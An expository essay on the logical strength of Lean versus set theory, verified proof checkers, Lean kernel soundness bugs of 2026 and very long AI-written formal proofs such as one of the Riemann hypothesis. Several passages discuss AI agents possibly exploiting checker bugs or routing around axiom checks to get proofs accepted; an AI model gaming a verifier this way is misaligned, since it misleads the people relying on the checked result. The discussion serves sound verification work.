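1. Suppose the set theory proves φ. The proof uses only some fixed number n of inaccessible cardinals, so φ is true in Werner's tree model for that n.
2. The natural numbers in the tree model correspond one to one with Lean's own type of natural numbers, and sums and products agree. The same holds for sets of numbers. So Lean proves φ about its own numbers.
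3. Conversely, suppose Lean proves φ. Carneiro's model shows in set theory that φ holds for the model's natural numbers, and these correspond to the usual ones in the same way.

Bresolin and Mamino have checked the first direction in Lean. They write of "infinitely many" inaccessible cardinals, but the result holds only for the separate axioms that there are at least n of them, one axiom for each n. It fails for the single axiom that there are infinitely many, because that axiom proves the arithmetical sentence that Lean's theory is consistent.

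The second step is essential because Lean can also construct models of ZFC with nonstandard numbers, including one that contains a "proof" of a contradiction in ZFC. What holds in such a model may be false of the standard natural numbers. Rute and Olšák reached the same argument for sentences about numbers in *Do Lean and Set theory prove the same arithmetic facts?* (2025), a discussion among Lean users. James Hanson added there that the argument extends to any structure that set theory can define uniquely up to a unique isomorphism, but not to theorems whose statements mention Lean's choice operator.

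### Universes and excluded middle without choice

In the tree model, replacement seemed to need the axiom of choice. Suppose each member x of a set determines exactly one tree y. To make a tree with these y as branches, we need a function that takes each x to its y. A proof that y exists is not enough, because Lean does not generally let a definition extract an object from a proof. Choice supplies the function. Without choice, one might expect the type theory to drop to about the strength of Zermelo set theory.

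Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, shows that it does not. Type 0, Type 1, Prop and excluded middle are enough to prove that ZF is consistent. The proof relies on an exception to the rule about extracting objects. Lean lets a function call itself repeatedly if there is a proof that the chain of calls cannot go on forever, even though that proof is only a proposition. Carneiro uses such a function to calculate ordinals, the numbers that index the levels of the set hierarchy:

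1. To find an ordinal, it is enough to find smaller ordinals that come arbitrarily close to it, or its immediate predecessor if it has one.
2. The function calls itself once to get one smaller ordinal. It uses the result to build a large set of names, and then calls itself for each name.
3. A proposition P determines whether each call counts. The function takes the union of the call's result over all proofs of P. If P is true, this is the result itself, and if P is false, it is the empty set. The function never has to decide which.
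4. The names cover all definable ways of approaching the ordinal from below within a suitable limit, so nobody has to choose one.

The method can fail only if there is an ordinal ρ above ω that no definable function on a set in V_ρ can approach. In that case, V_ρ satisfies replacement and is a model of ZF. If there is no such ρ, the method works for every ordinal, and the trees satisfy replacement. By excluded middle, one of the two cases holds, so ZF has a model.

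The proof takes about 2,000 lines of Lean, and Lean reports that it uses no axioms, because excluded middle is a hypothesis of the theorem. Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code and proposed several constructions, including the recursion and the rule for naming functions. Carneiro had already guessed in Carneiro and Paz (2024) that Lean would keep its consistency strength without its axioms, but this is still open. Carneiro expects n + 2 universes with excluded middle to give ZF with n inaccessible cardinals, but has not checked this, and does not know whether the type theory proves Con(ZF) without excluded middle.

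### What each kind of theorem requires

Accepting a theorem proved in a strong theory S does not always require accepting S's axioms. It depends on the form of the theorem.

For a universal sentence, the consistency of S is enough, because S can refute any false one by calculation. A weak theory such as elementary arithmetic can carry out this reasoning. Given a proof in S with m symbols, it first verifies the proof by running the checker. It then proves that any counterexample would give a contradiction in S. The result is a proof of "if S is consistent, then the theorem holds", whose length is polynomial in m and in the number of steps the checker takes. (The second number matters for Lean, where a short proof can call for a long calculation.)

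So for universal sentences, elementary arithmetic with Con(S) as an axiom has proofs almost as short as those in S. The inaccessible cardinals may help people find a proof, but readers don't need to assume that these cardinals exist. Even a reader who doubts that S is consistent can conclude that if S has no contradiction of at most N symbols, the theorem has no counterexample that S can verify in fewer than roughly N − m symbols.

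The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of a function on the complex numbers, but it is equivalent to a universal sentence. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved that it holds if and only if, for every n ≥ 1, the sum of the divisors of n is at most

H + eᴴ log H, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28, and the right-hand side is about 28.32. If the inequality fails for some n, a calculation to enough decimal places will show it. The hypothesis is therefore true exactly when no pair of a number n and a precision gives a counterexample, and a program can test each pair.

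Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean with the AI model Claude in November 2026. Lean's theory can also prove Lagarias's theorem that the hypothesis is equivalent to a universal sentence about divisors, so it proves that sentence. If Lean's theory is consistent, the sentence is true, and the Riemann hypothesis then follows by Lagarias's theorem, which needs only ordinary analysis. Someone who thinks inaccessible cardinals are a consistent fiction can therefore accept the result, provided that the checker worked correctly. Any one proof uses finitely many universes, so the consistency of ZFC with some fixed number of inaccessible cardinals is enough.

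To trust a proof in S that a program halts on every input, we have to assume more than that S is consistent. The twin prime conjecture is a claim of this kind, since it states that a program searching for a pair of twin primes above its input always halts. A consistent theory can prove that a program halts when it actually runs forever, as PA does with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. We therefore assume that S is sound for existential sentences, meaning that whenever S proves that some number passes a test, one does. If S proves that the program halts on every input, it also proves that it halts on any particular input, and by this assumption it does.

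Accepting proofs of more complicated claims about numbers, such as "this program halts on all but finitely many inputs", can require assuming still more soundness. If inaccessible cardinals exist, the theory has models with the ordinary natural numbers, so every arithmetical theorem of Lean is true. Believing in inaccessible cardinals is therefore one way to justify accepting a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, but it assumes more than the conjecture requires.

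### Reasons to accept inaccessible cardinals, and doubts

ZFC cannot prove that if ZFC is consistent, then so is ZFC with an inaccessible cardinal. The larger theory proves Con(ZFC), so if ZFC could prove this, the larger theory would prove its own consistency. Accepting even just the consistency of inaccessible cardinals therefore requires assuming more than the consistency of ZFC.

One argument for inaccessible cardinals starts from the axiom of infinity. The first infinite cardinal has every defining property of an inaccessible cardinal except uncountability, because finite sets have finite power sets and any finite collection of finite numbers has a finite upper bound. Mathematicians accept that the finite levels do not contain all the sets, so it seems arbitrary to stop at the levels that replacement and power sets can reach. Gödel argued along these lines in 1947 that such axioms only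 continue the idea of building sets in levels. This argument relies on what the concept of a set includes, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that the concept describes anything.

Set theorists have also worked for decades with much larger cardinals, whose existence implies that inaccessible cardinals exist, and a contradiction from inaccessible cardinals would have undermined all of that work. None has been found, although set theorists do look for contradictions. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen used the axiom of choice to refute one of the strongest large-cardinal axioms proposed. This record is evidence that inaccessible cardinals are consistent, though limited, because Parikh's theories show that a proof of a contradiction can be too long for anyone to find.

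Paulson (2025), in *Set theory with types*, objects that even ZF is "much, much too large for any imaginable purpose" and regrets that people want still stronger systems. He quotes N. G. de Bruijn, who wrote in 1973 that most mathematicians would be content with a world that contains every finite stage of a sequence like ℕ, its power set and so on, but not their union. Paulson reached a similar view after formalizing a range of mathematics in higher-order logic. He argues that strong axioms are unnecessary, not that they are inconsistent. His argument also concerns which theorems are provable. The speedup theorems leave open whether some of those theorems have usable proofs only with stronger axioms.

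In practice, the choice of proof assistant often determines how strong a theory a proof is written in. In Buzzard and Rute (2025), Kevin Buzzard, who is formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, insists that Wiles's original proof did not use universes. Buzzard's version will still be a proof in Lean's theory, which is stronger than ZFC. The proof could probably do without inaccessible cardinals, but Buzzard reports that removing them from finished Lean proofs is hard because universes occur everywhere in the theory. In a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute, Carneiro described plans for a tool that would automatically check whether a Lean proof also works in ZFC.

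## Proofs that a proof checker is sound, 2006 to 2026

Even if ZFC with inaccessible cardinals is consistent, a Lean proof is trustworthy only if the program that checked it works correctly. Since 2006, researchers have used proof assistants to prove theorems about such programs, including some about the same proof assistant that checked the theorem.

### Three things that can fail

A proof assistant may accept a false theorem because of its axioms, the design of its logic or the checking program:

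- The axioms may be inconsistent or false. PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent proves a false theorem even on a perfect checker.
- A rule of the logic may be wrong. Early versions of HOL, the ancestor of HOL Light, let a definition depend on a type that the defined constant did not mention. One could define a constant c as "type A has only one member" for an unspecified A. Then c is true if A has one member and false if A is the type of truth values, which is a contradiction.
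- The program may not follow the rules. Some HOL functions failed to rename variables when they should have. If we put y for x in "some y differs from x" without renaming, we get "some y differs from y".

Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, reports both kinds of error in HOL.

The checking program also depends on the software that runs it. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, put the source code of typical programming language systems at 15 to 50 megabytes, while the critical part of a proof assistant may have only a few thousand lines. Ilunga (2026), in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, describes a bug that made Lean mark a nonsensical proof as correct. The bug was in the software that runs Lean's kernel, not in the kernel's own code.

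### What the second incompleteness theorem rules out

Let T be the logic that a checker implements. T may well prove that the program accepts exactly the proofs in T. But if T also proved that the program never accepts a proof of a contradiction, it would prove Con(T), and no consistent T can do that. Such a proof would not be evidence that T is consistent, because an inconsistent T also proves Con(T).

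T can often prove that its own rules are sound, meaning that a rule's conclusion holds in every structure where its premises hold. Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, compare this to the textbook proof in ZF that first-order logic is sound. Such a proof does not show that T is consistent, because there may be no structure that satisfies T's axioms. To prove that there is one, we have to weaken the logic we are studying or study it in a stronger logic.

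### Harrison's two proofs about HOL Light

Harrison described the functions of HOL Light's kernel, which has about 400 lines of code, in HOL Light's own logic. He assigned a set to every type and a member of that set to every term of that type. He then proved, rule by rule, that every provable statement is true under this interpretation. Some statements are false, so not everything is provable, which means the logic is consistent.

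The interpretation needs a collection large enough to contain the sets for all the types. Its size depends on the axiom of infinity:

- Without the axiom, a single individual is enough and every type is finite, so any infinite set has room for all of them. HOL Light, which does have the axiom, therefore proves that its logic without the axiom is consistent.
- With the axiom, the types include an infinite one, its power set, the power set of that, and so on. HOL Light cannot prove that any type is larger than all of these. Harrison therefore added an axiom that there is an infinite size larger than that of the natural numbers, and larger than 2 to the power κ whenever it is larger than κ. ZF proves that such a size exists.

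The rest of the proof is almost the same in both cases. The result about the weakened logic is useful even though people use HOL Light with the axiom of infinity. According to Harrison, almost all implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved variable renaming. Such bugs lead to a contradiction with or without the axiom, so a correctness proof for the weakened system would expose them.

A bug in HOL Light might also have caused it to accept a wrong correctness proof. Harrison replies that a bug nobody has noticed elsewhere is unlikely to appear for the first time in this proof. He adds that Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but very different code, can also check the proof. The first reply is weaker if someone is looking for a bug to exploit, because it relies on errors being accidental.

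Harrison's model of the kernel left out the rules for definitions, which had caused one of the earlier errors in HOL. It also did not cover a known weakness of the programming language OCaml that let a program change the characters of a name inside a theorem the kernel had already approved.

### Down to the machine code

Kumar and colleagues extended the proof to cover definitions. They proved that HOL is consistent if some membership relation satisfies the axioms of Zermelo set theory, and they stated this condition as an explicit hypothesis instead of adding an axiom to HOL. They also produced a kernel in CakeML, a programming language with a mathematically exact definition, and proved that the kernel follows HOL's rules.

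Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar completed this work in *Candle* (2022), which presents a verified copy of HOL Light. They proved that every theorem the copy's machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. The proof assistant HOL4 checked their proof, but nobody has verified HOL4 in the same way.

Davis and Myreen had already proved a similar theorem about Milawa, a proof assistant for recursive functions on finite objects. Its logic is weaker than higher-order logic, so HOL4 can prove it sound without any extra assumption about sets. The theorem covers the 1,700 lines of Milawa's kernel and the 8,200 lines of machine code that run it. It does not cover a 200-line program that allocates memory, and it assumes the processor works as specified.

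### Reflection

Milawa's original checker accepts only proofs written in full detail, which are very long. In 1979 Martin Davis and Jacob Schwartz studied how a checker could accept new rules of inference after a proof that they were sound, which logicians call reflection. In Milawa, a user can replace the current checker with a new one if the current checker accepts a proof that every formula the new checker can verify also has a proof the original checker would accept.

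Milawa goes through ten such extensions when it starts. The last checkers accept rewriting and case distinctions as single steps. The detailed proofs still exist in principle, but nobody has to write them out.

In theory, a new rule can shorten proofs enormously. For the tower function f, PA can prove that it has a proof of Con(PA, f(n)) for every n, although these proofs soon become too long to write down. A checker for PA could therefore include a rule that accepts each of these statements in one step. Because the rule adds no theorems, there is still a computable limit on how much it can shorten proofs.

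In practice the benefits have been smaller. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) cite a 1995 survey by Harrison that found no evidence that reflection had made any infeasible proof method feasible, though it could save considerable time. They add that reflection later played an important part in the computer-checked proof of the four colour theorem.

Reflection can be unsafe even when the logic is consistent. Let T be PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, a theory that is consistent but unsound. T proves that every formula has a proof in T, so a new checker that accepts everything, including 0 = 1, could be verified in T. Relying on reflection therefore requires assuming that whenever the logic proves that a formula has a proof, that proof exists. For Milawa, the HOL4 theorem justifies this assumption by showing that no sequence of checker replacements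 can lead to a false theorem.

### When reflection needs a stronger axiom

Replacing the checker does not add the statement "if φ is provable, then φ" to the logic T. If φ is 0 = 1, this statement is equivalent to Con(T), so a consistent T does not prove it. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves the statement only if it proves φ. Adding the statement as an axiom for every φ therefore gives new theorems. It also shortens the proofs of some old theorems, and by the Ehrenfeucht–Mycielski theorem, no computable function bounds how much shorter they can get.

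Fallenstein and Kumar derived statements of the form "if φ is provable in HOL, then φ" in HOL4 by assuming that an inaccessible cardinal exists. They used the cardinal to build a model of HOL that contains exact copies of the objects that φ is about. If φ is provable in HOL, it is true in the model, and because the copies are exact, it is also true of the original objects. One inaccessible cardinal is enough if the proof of φ uses only the ordinary axioms of HOL. If the proof also assumes n inaccessible cardinals, the argument needs n + 1.

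The extra cardinals matter for a system that replaces itself, such as an operating system that installs an update only if the update comes with a proof that it is safe. If the update can install further updates in the same way, its safety proof also needs reflection, and each generation of updates requires another inaccessible cardinal. Fallenstein and Kumar allow any finite number of updates by assuming that, for every n, there are at least n inaccessible cardinals.

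### The Lean kernel bugs of 2026

Harrison's 2006 slides describe the "robust view" that bugs in proof assistants do happen but are unlikely to produce apparent proofs of real results. Lean's record long supported this view. Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel in Lean 3's entire release history. Lean users could also recheck proofs with external checkers, in the hope that different programs would not have the same bugs.

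On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean's kernel accepted. De Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) explains that the kernel dropped part of a certain kind of type definition before checking it. The mistake was in the program, not in Lean's logic. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour after the report.

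The file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main external checker, which Chris Bailey had written independently in another programming language. Nanoda checked the part that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug let through an expression in that part. Nanoda's developers had fixed the bug a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

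Someone can build an invalid proof that passes two independent checkers by exploiting a different bug in each, though the two would rarely fail on the same proof if bugs turned up at random. Checkers may also share a bug because they share code. Carneiro's checker lean4lean had the same bug as Lean's official kernel because he had adapted that part from it.

OpenAI helped Lean's developers by using an AI model specialized in cybersecurity, which found several more mistakes in the kernel. The independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that some people worried that AI agents would exploit such bugs instead of finding real proofs, but that he had not seen an agent try this unless explicitly asked to. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* nevertheless groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead,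 and recommends stricter checks for them.

### Con-leche, con-ron and lean4lean

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, first tried to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory, but this was too slow for practical use. He then supervised Anthropic's Claude models as they wrote a checker called con-leche in Lean and proved it consistent. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche never accepts a proof of a contradiction.

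The proof follows Carneiro's model of Lean's type theory in ZFC with inaccessible cardinals, and it assumes that this set theory is consistent. Lean cannot remove this assumption for its whole logic, because Lean would then prove its own consistency. For proofs that use at most a fixed number of universes, Lean could in principle do without the assumption, because its higher universes are enough to prove that the theory of the lower ones is consistent. This would resemble Harrison's result about HOL Light without the axiom of infinity.

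Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight threads, and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. The consistency proof therefore covers a checker fast enough for practical use, including for features of Lean 4 that Carneiro's 2019 proof did not cover.

Bugs in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make con-leche accept a wrong proof. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron. He then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm. Con-ron uses a different compiler and runtime, which are unlikely to have the same bugs. But it relies on con-leche's consistency proof, so it provides no independent evidence that the algorithm is sound.

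Carneiro's project to verify lean4lean began earlier and was still unfinished in the autumn of 2026. In August its consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, the part of Lean where the July bug occurred. In October de Moura expected the verification to be finished within a few months. On 3 December Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had finished the theoretical part, but nobody had published it. Verifying lean4lean would be especially useful because it closely follows the official kernel, which most Lean users rely on, so the proof would also test that kernel's design.

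### The circle that remains

The official Lean kernel checked the proof that con-leche is consistent. That kernel is unverified, and its bugs were the reason for writing con-leche. Con-leche could recheck its own consistency proof, but as Kumar and colleagues point out, a faulty checker might also fail to detect a mistake in its own correctness proof.

Other checkers can provide better evidence, because a mistake in the consistency proof would have to get past all of them. The proof is also a fixed text, so people can check it again whenever someone finds and fixes a bug. They do not have to repeat this for every theorem that con-leche accepts. But more checkers help with only some of the possible faults:

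| Possible fault | Can another checker reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A programming mistake in one kernel | Usually, unless the proof exploits a different bug in each |
| A mistake copied between kernels | Only if the new checker does not share the code |
| A bug in the compiler, runtime or hardware | Yes, if the new checker uses different ones |
| A flaw in the rules of Lean's logic | No, if it follows the same rules |
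| Inconsistent axioms | No |
| A theorem that does not mean what its author intended | No |

The proof about con-leche addresses flaws in the rules, because it shows that everything the rules allow con-leche to accept has a model. It can't address an inconsistency in the set theory, because it assumes that the theory is consistent. If the theory is inconsistent, a perfect checker would be right to accept a proof of a contradiction. A stronger set theory could prove that this one is consistent, but we would then have to trust the stronger theory.

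A proof checker also cannot determine whether a formal statement expresses the intended theorem. A correct proof may use the wrong definition, so someone still has to read the statement and the definitions it uses.

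## Machine-written proofs of millions of lines, 2026

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code, without a paper. He chose not to publish a prose version, drafted with Claude, that ran past 250,000 pages. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier 2026) describes an archive of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines, around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Nobody was going to check the archive by reading it, so mathematicians had to rely on programs.

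### What the checkers accepted

Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran most of the early checks and published the logs. The proof's five main theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four others, including the corresponding statement for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions used to study primes in arithmetic progressions. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof takes up 61.6 GB when exported as one file for other checkers. The file contains 1,468,418 declarations, each a single definition or theorem. The five theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms: choice, propositional extensionality, and a rule that equivalent objects become equal when grouped into classes.

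| Checker | Input | Result on 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Each file separately | Accepted all 175,187 |
| lean4lean | Each file separately | Accepted all, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on steps |
| nanoda | The whole export | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | The whole export | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |

The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the file because they did not support one type definition in it. A newer version of con-leche supported the definition, and Maier reports that con-ron had also accepted the proof by 22 November. The official kernel can use only one thread, and its check of the whole export was still running that morning.

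### The same theorems in 76,000 lines

Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same five theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the new proof's length as about 76,000 lines in a compact edition and 300,000 in a readable one. The compact edition is more than 200 times shorter than the original. Six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run.

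A known proof shows only that the shortest proof is no longer than that. The Riemann hypothesis had a Lean proof of 17 million lines on 24 November and has one of 76,000 lines now, but neither shows that a proof must be that long. Proving a lower bound would require ruling out every shorter proof. The known methods for doing this work only for sentences closely tied to consistency and for existential sentences whose smallest witness is enormous. Nobody has shown that the Riemann hypothesis is either kind, so even a ten-page proof has not been ruled out.

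Lines of Lean code are also a poor measure of length. A line can call a program that constructs a large part of the proof, and the two editions of the short version differ by a factor of four although they come from the same rewriting. The size of the export is closer to the proof's length in symbols, but the export stores a repeated expression once and refers back to it, so the proof would be longer if written out in full. These counts also leave out the 2.5 million lines of Mathlib, which both versions use.

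A 61.6 GB proof has about 6 × 10¹⁰ characters, whereas any proof in PA of the sentence G(N) for N = 10¹⁰⁰ has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. Machine-written proofs are far too long for people to read, but they are tiny compared with the proofs in the speedup theorems.

### Other long formal proofs

Before AI systems could write formal proofs, people wrote them by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres in three dimensions, took about 20 work-years, according to Hales's *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). In August 2026 Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, which dozens of AI agents wrote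 in 24 days. The largest development in the table is a proof of the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, a result in information theory.

| Theorem | Lines of code | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | about 500,000 | Hales |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | about 500,000, later 200,000 | Hales |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | about 13 million | Anthropic |
| Riemann hypothesis | about 17 million, later 76,000 | Rubinstein |
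| Classification of finite simple groups | about 43.1 million | Axiom |
| General Courtade–Kumar theorem | over 50 million | de Moura |

These numbers partly reflect how the AI systems worked. In the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about 2.5 million lines are program-generated boilerplate, and Anthropic counts 533,000 small lemmas used only in their own file. The original proof of the classification fills roughly 15,000 printed pages, so the formal version has almost 2,900 lines per page. Some of that length is normal because a formal proof must include every step, but the Riemann hypothesis example shows how much can be redundant. Nobody seems to have tried to shorten the classification proof in the same way yet.

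De Moura writes that the external checkers, which read a whole export at once, do not scale to developments of this size. He adds that people are already proposing libraries of more than a billion lines.

### Buzzard's four questions

A checker can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's release, Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one by an AI system, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

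1. Does the formal statement match the theorem it is supposed to express?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not a similar one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Programs can answer the last three, though the second can require powerful hardware. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and he needed one with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. For the third, a tool called Comparator tests whether the proof establishes exactly the statements in a separate file that contains nothing else.

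The first question needs a person. Buzzard's example is a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ is never cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. An AI system could not prove this version, since it is false, but other mistakes make a theorem easier. In October OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, Buzzard found that the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. (OpenAI had not claimed that it did.)

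The first question was unusually easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis because the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor a trivial zero (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of s is 1/2. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four questions a day after the release.

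The statements about Dirichlet L-functions were new, so they needed more care. They cover zeros whose real part lies strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* points out that some of these functions have a column of zeros with real part exactly 0. A statement with "at least 0" instead of "greater than 0" would be false.

How much one has to read depends on the definitions. The file with the five statements, together with everything in Mathlib that they rest on, has 51,692 declarations. Hardly anyone reads all of these, but many people have used the definitions for years, and a wrong one would probably have caused problems elsewhere. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions that have no such history. They are in a library written by AI and include most of the 26 exceptional groups that belong to no infinite family. Buzzard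 had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of these definitions.

He considers the proof itself the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the list. If a wrong definition left out a real group, "every finite simple group is on the list" would be false and so have no proof. But the proof is no evidence against a definition that lets in too many groups, because that mistake would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, and every checker would accept it.

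### Axioms and understanding

Buzzard said that the AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has "no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics". Lean's axioms go beyond ZFC. A reader of the Riemann hypothesis proof can assume less than the truth of those axioms, because if Lean's theory is consistent, any universal sentence about whole numbers that it proves is true. Maier reports that volunteers have combined the proof with an earlier formalization to derive Robin's inequality, a bound on sums of divisors that is equivalent to the hypothesis. Their derivation passed a full Comparator run, so the step from the zeros of a function to a statement about whole numbers has also been checked by computer.

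None of this explains why the hypothesis is true. When Maier wrote, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole argument. Rubinstein has been writing a guide with the help of several AI models. Its second version, which is 265 pages long, reduces the hypothesis to one main inequality and that inequality to thirteen statements, none of which it proves outright. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the mathematician Terence Tao places the result at the far end of a range from readable proofs to proofs that exist only in Lean.

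In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues argue that a formal proof of a theorem nobody seriously doubted is valuable only for what it offers beyond correctness. They expect the 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting use. In another project, on sphere packing in eight dimensions, the team found it easier to rewrite the AI-generated code from scratch than to clean it up.

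That seems right for Fermat's Last Theorem, but the Riemann hypothesis was open, so most of what people learned from its proof was that the hypothesis is true. The classification falls in between. Mathematicians already accepted it, but the formal proof had to depart from the published argument in 34 noteworthy places.

### Do AI provers need stronger axioms?

Given the speedup theorems, one might expect AI systems rewarded for finding proofs to learn to use stronger axioms. Adding any axiom that a theory cannot prove shortens some of the theory's proofs by more than any computable function, and shorter proofs are easier to find, other things being equal.

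So far, no AI-written proof seems to have used an additional axiom to make the proof shorter. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses the three standard axioms, and Carneiro's largely AI-written proof that ZF is consistent does not even use the axiom of choice.

However, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Comparator checks the axioms as well as the statement and rejects any proof that uses an unapproved axiom. AI systems therefore gain nothing by using such an axiom, and we cannot tell from their proofs whether one would have helped.

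A prover could get around a check for new axioms by making the axiom a hypothesis. If adding an axiom A shortens the proof of a theorem C, then "if A, then C" has a short proof without any new axiom. Claude's consistency proof for con-leche has this form, but it needs its assumption about set theory to prove the theorem at all, rather than to shorten the proof.

The theorems also give little reason to expect the effect in ordinary mathematics. They guarantee that some proofs get shorter, but the known examples are mostly about proofs or enormous numbers. Lean's theory is already far stronger than most number theory seems to need. Sernau and colleagues shortened a proof more than 200 times without changing the axioms, and for now, better lemmas seem a much more promising way to shorten AI-written proofs. A direct test would be to give one system the same open problems with and without a large-cardinal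 axiom and see whether it solves more with the axiom.

### Friedman's demand for proofs in ZFC

Harvey Friedman wants proofs in ZFC rather than in systems with stronger axioms. In a statement of 10 October 2026, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), he was surprised that Lean does not produce ZFC proofs. He did not object to Lean using a more convenient format for everyday work, but said that "upon certifying correctness, it must export a primitive notation ZFC proof". He would also accept ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals "as a scheme", meaning a separate axiom for each finite number of them.

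The two versions would differ enormously in difficulty. Exporting to ZFC itself is sometimes impossible, because Lean proves that ZF is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove if it is itself consistent. For theorems that both theories prove, no computable function bounds how much longer the ZFC proof may be. Number theorists would be surprised if the Riemann hypothesis had only enormous proofs in ZFC, but no general method can guarantee a ZFC proof of reasonable length for every theorem Lean proves.

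The prospects are much better when set theory includes the inaccessible cardinals. Bresolin and Mamino showed that this set theory proves the same sentences about numbers and sets of numbers as Lean. This result does not by itself limit the length of the translated proof. But with enough inaccessible cardinals, set theory can prove that every theorem a correct checker accepts is true in Carneiro's model of Lean. A proof of a particular theorem can then reproduce the checker's run on it.

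The resulting proof is at most polynomially longer than the checker's run, but con-leche's run on the Riemann hypothesis used up to 12,500 seconds of processor time, or very roughly 40 trillion instructions. Even at 100 symbols per instruction, the proof would fill about four petabytes. It would also be a proof that a program accepted another proof, which is probably not what Friedman has in mind.

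A direct translation could be shorter. Breitner's abandoned checker used this approach and had processed a sizeable part of Mathlib, but he gave it up as too slow. It was slow partly because it had to build and pass around large formulas. It also had to repeat checks that were unnecessary for correctness, such as confirming that something was a function before applying it, because the set-theoretic proof had to include them.

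Using "primitive notation" could lengthen a proof further, because removing definitions can make formulas enormous, as it does for Bourbaki's number 1. A usable export would have to keep definitions and lemmas, as Metamath does.

Friedman would gain a proof in a simple, familiar logic, for which anyone could write a small checker. This would remove doubts about the rules of Lean's type theory, but con-leche's consistency proof already addresses those.

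### Safety proofs for AI-built software

Some researchers want machine-checked proofs for more than mathematics. In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that an AI system should come with a proof that it is safe. This requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that can certify that the system meets the specification in that model. The idea is much older for ordinary software, but the proofs took a lot of work. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, gives the example of seL4, a small operating system kernel whose engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. Langley expects language models to change this, because once the statement is right, usually all that matters is that a proof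 exists.

The claim that a program never does anything forbidden is usually a universal statement about its inputs and running time, so some safe programs have no safety proof in a given theory. For example, suppose a controller searches for a contradiction in Lean's theory and opens a valve only if it finds one. If the theory is consistent, the valve stays shut, but Lean cannot prove that it will. For programs that do have safety proofs, no computable function of program length bounds the length of their shortest safety proofs.

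These theorems concern arbitrary programs, but developers can choose programs that are easier to verify. An AI system could write the software and its proof together, and discard any design whose proof turned out too long. The seL4 figures suggest that, for carefully designed code, the proof's length can stay within a modest multiple of the program's. The theorems show that the requirement will exclude some safe programs and that failure to find a proof is not evidence of danger, but they do not show that the requirement is impractical.

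If we only ask for safety over a limited time and for inputs of limited size, a proof always exists, because one can check every case. That proof may be exponentially long, though. Whether some proof system always has polynomial-length proofs of such statements is an open question, equivalent to whether NP = coNP.

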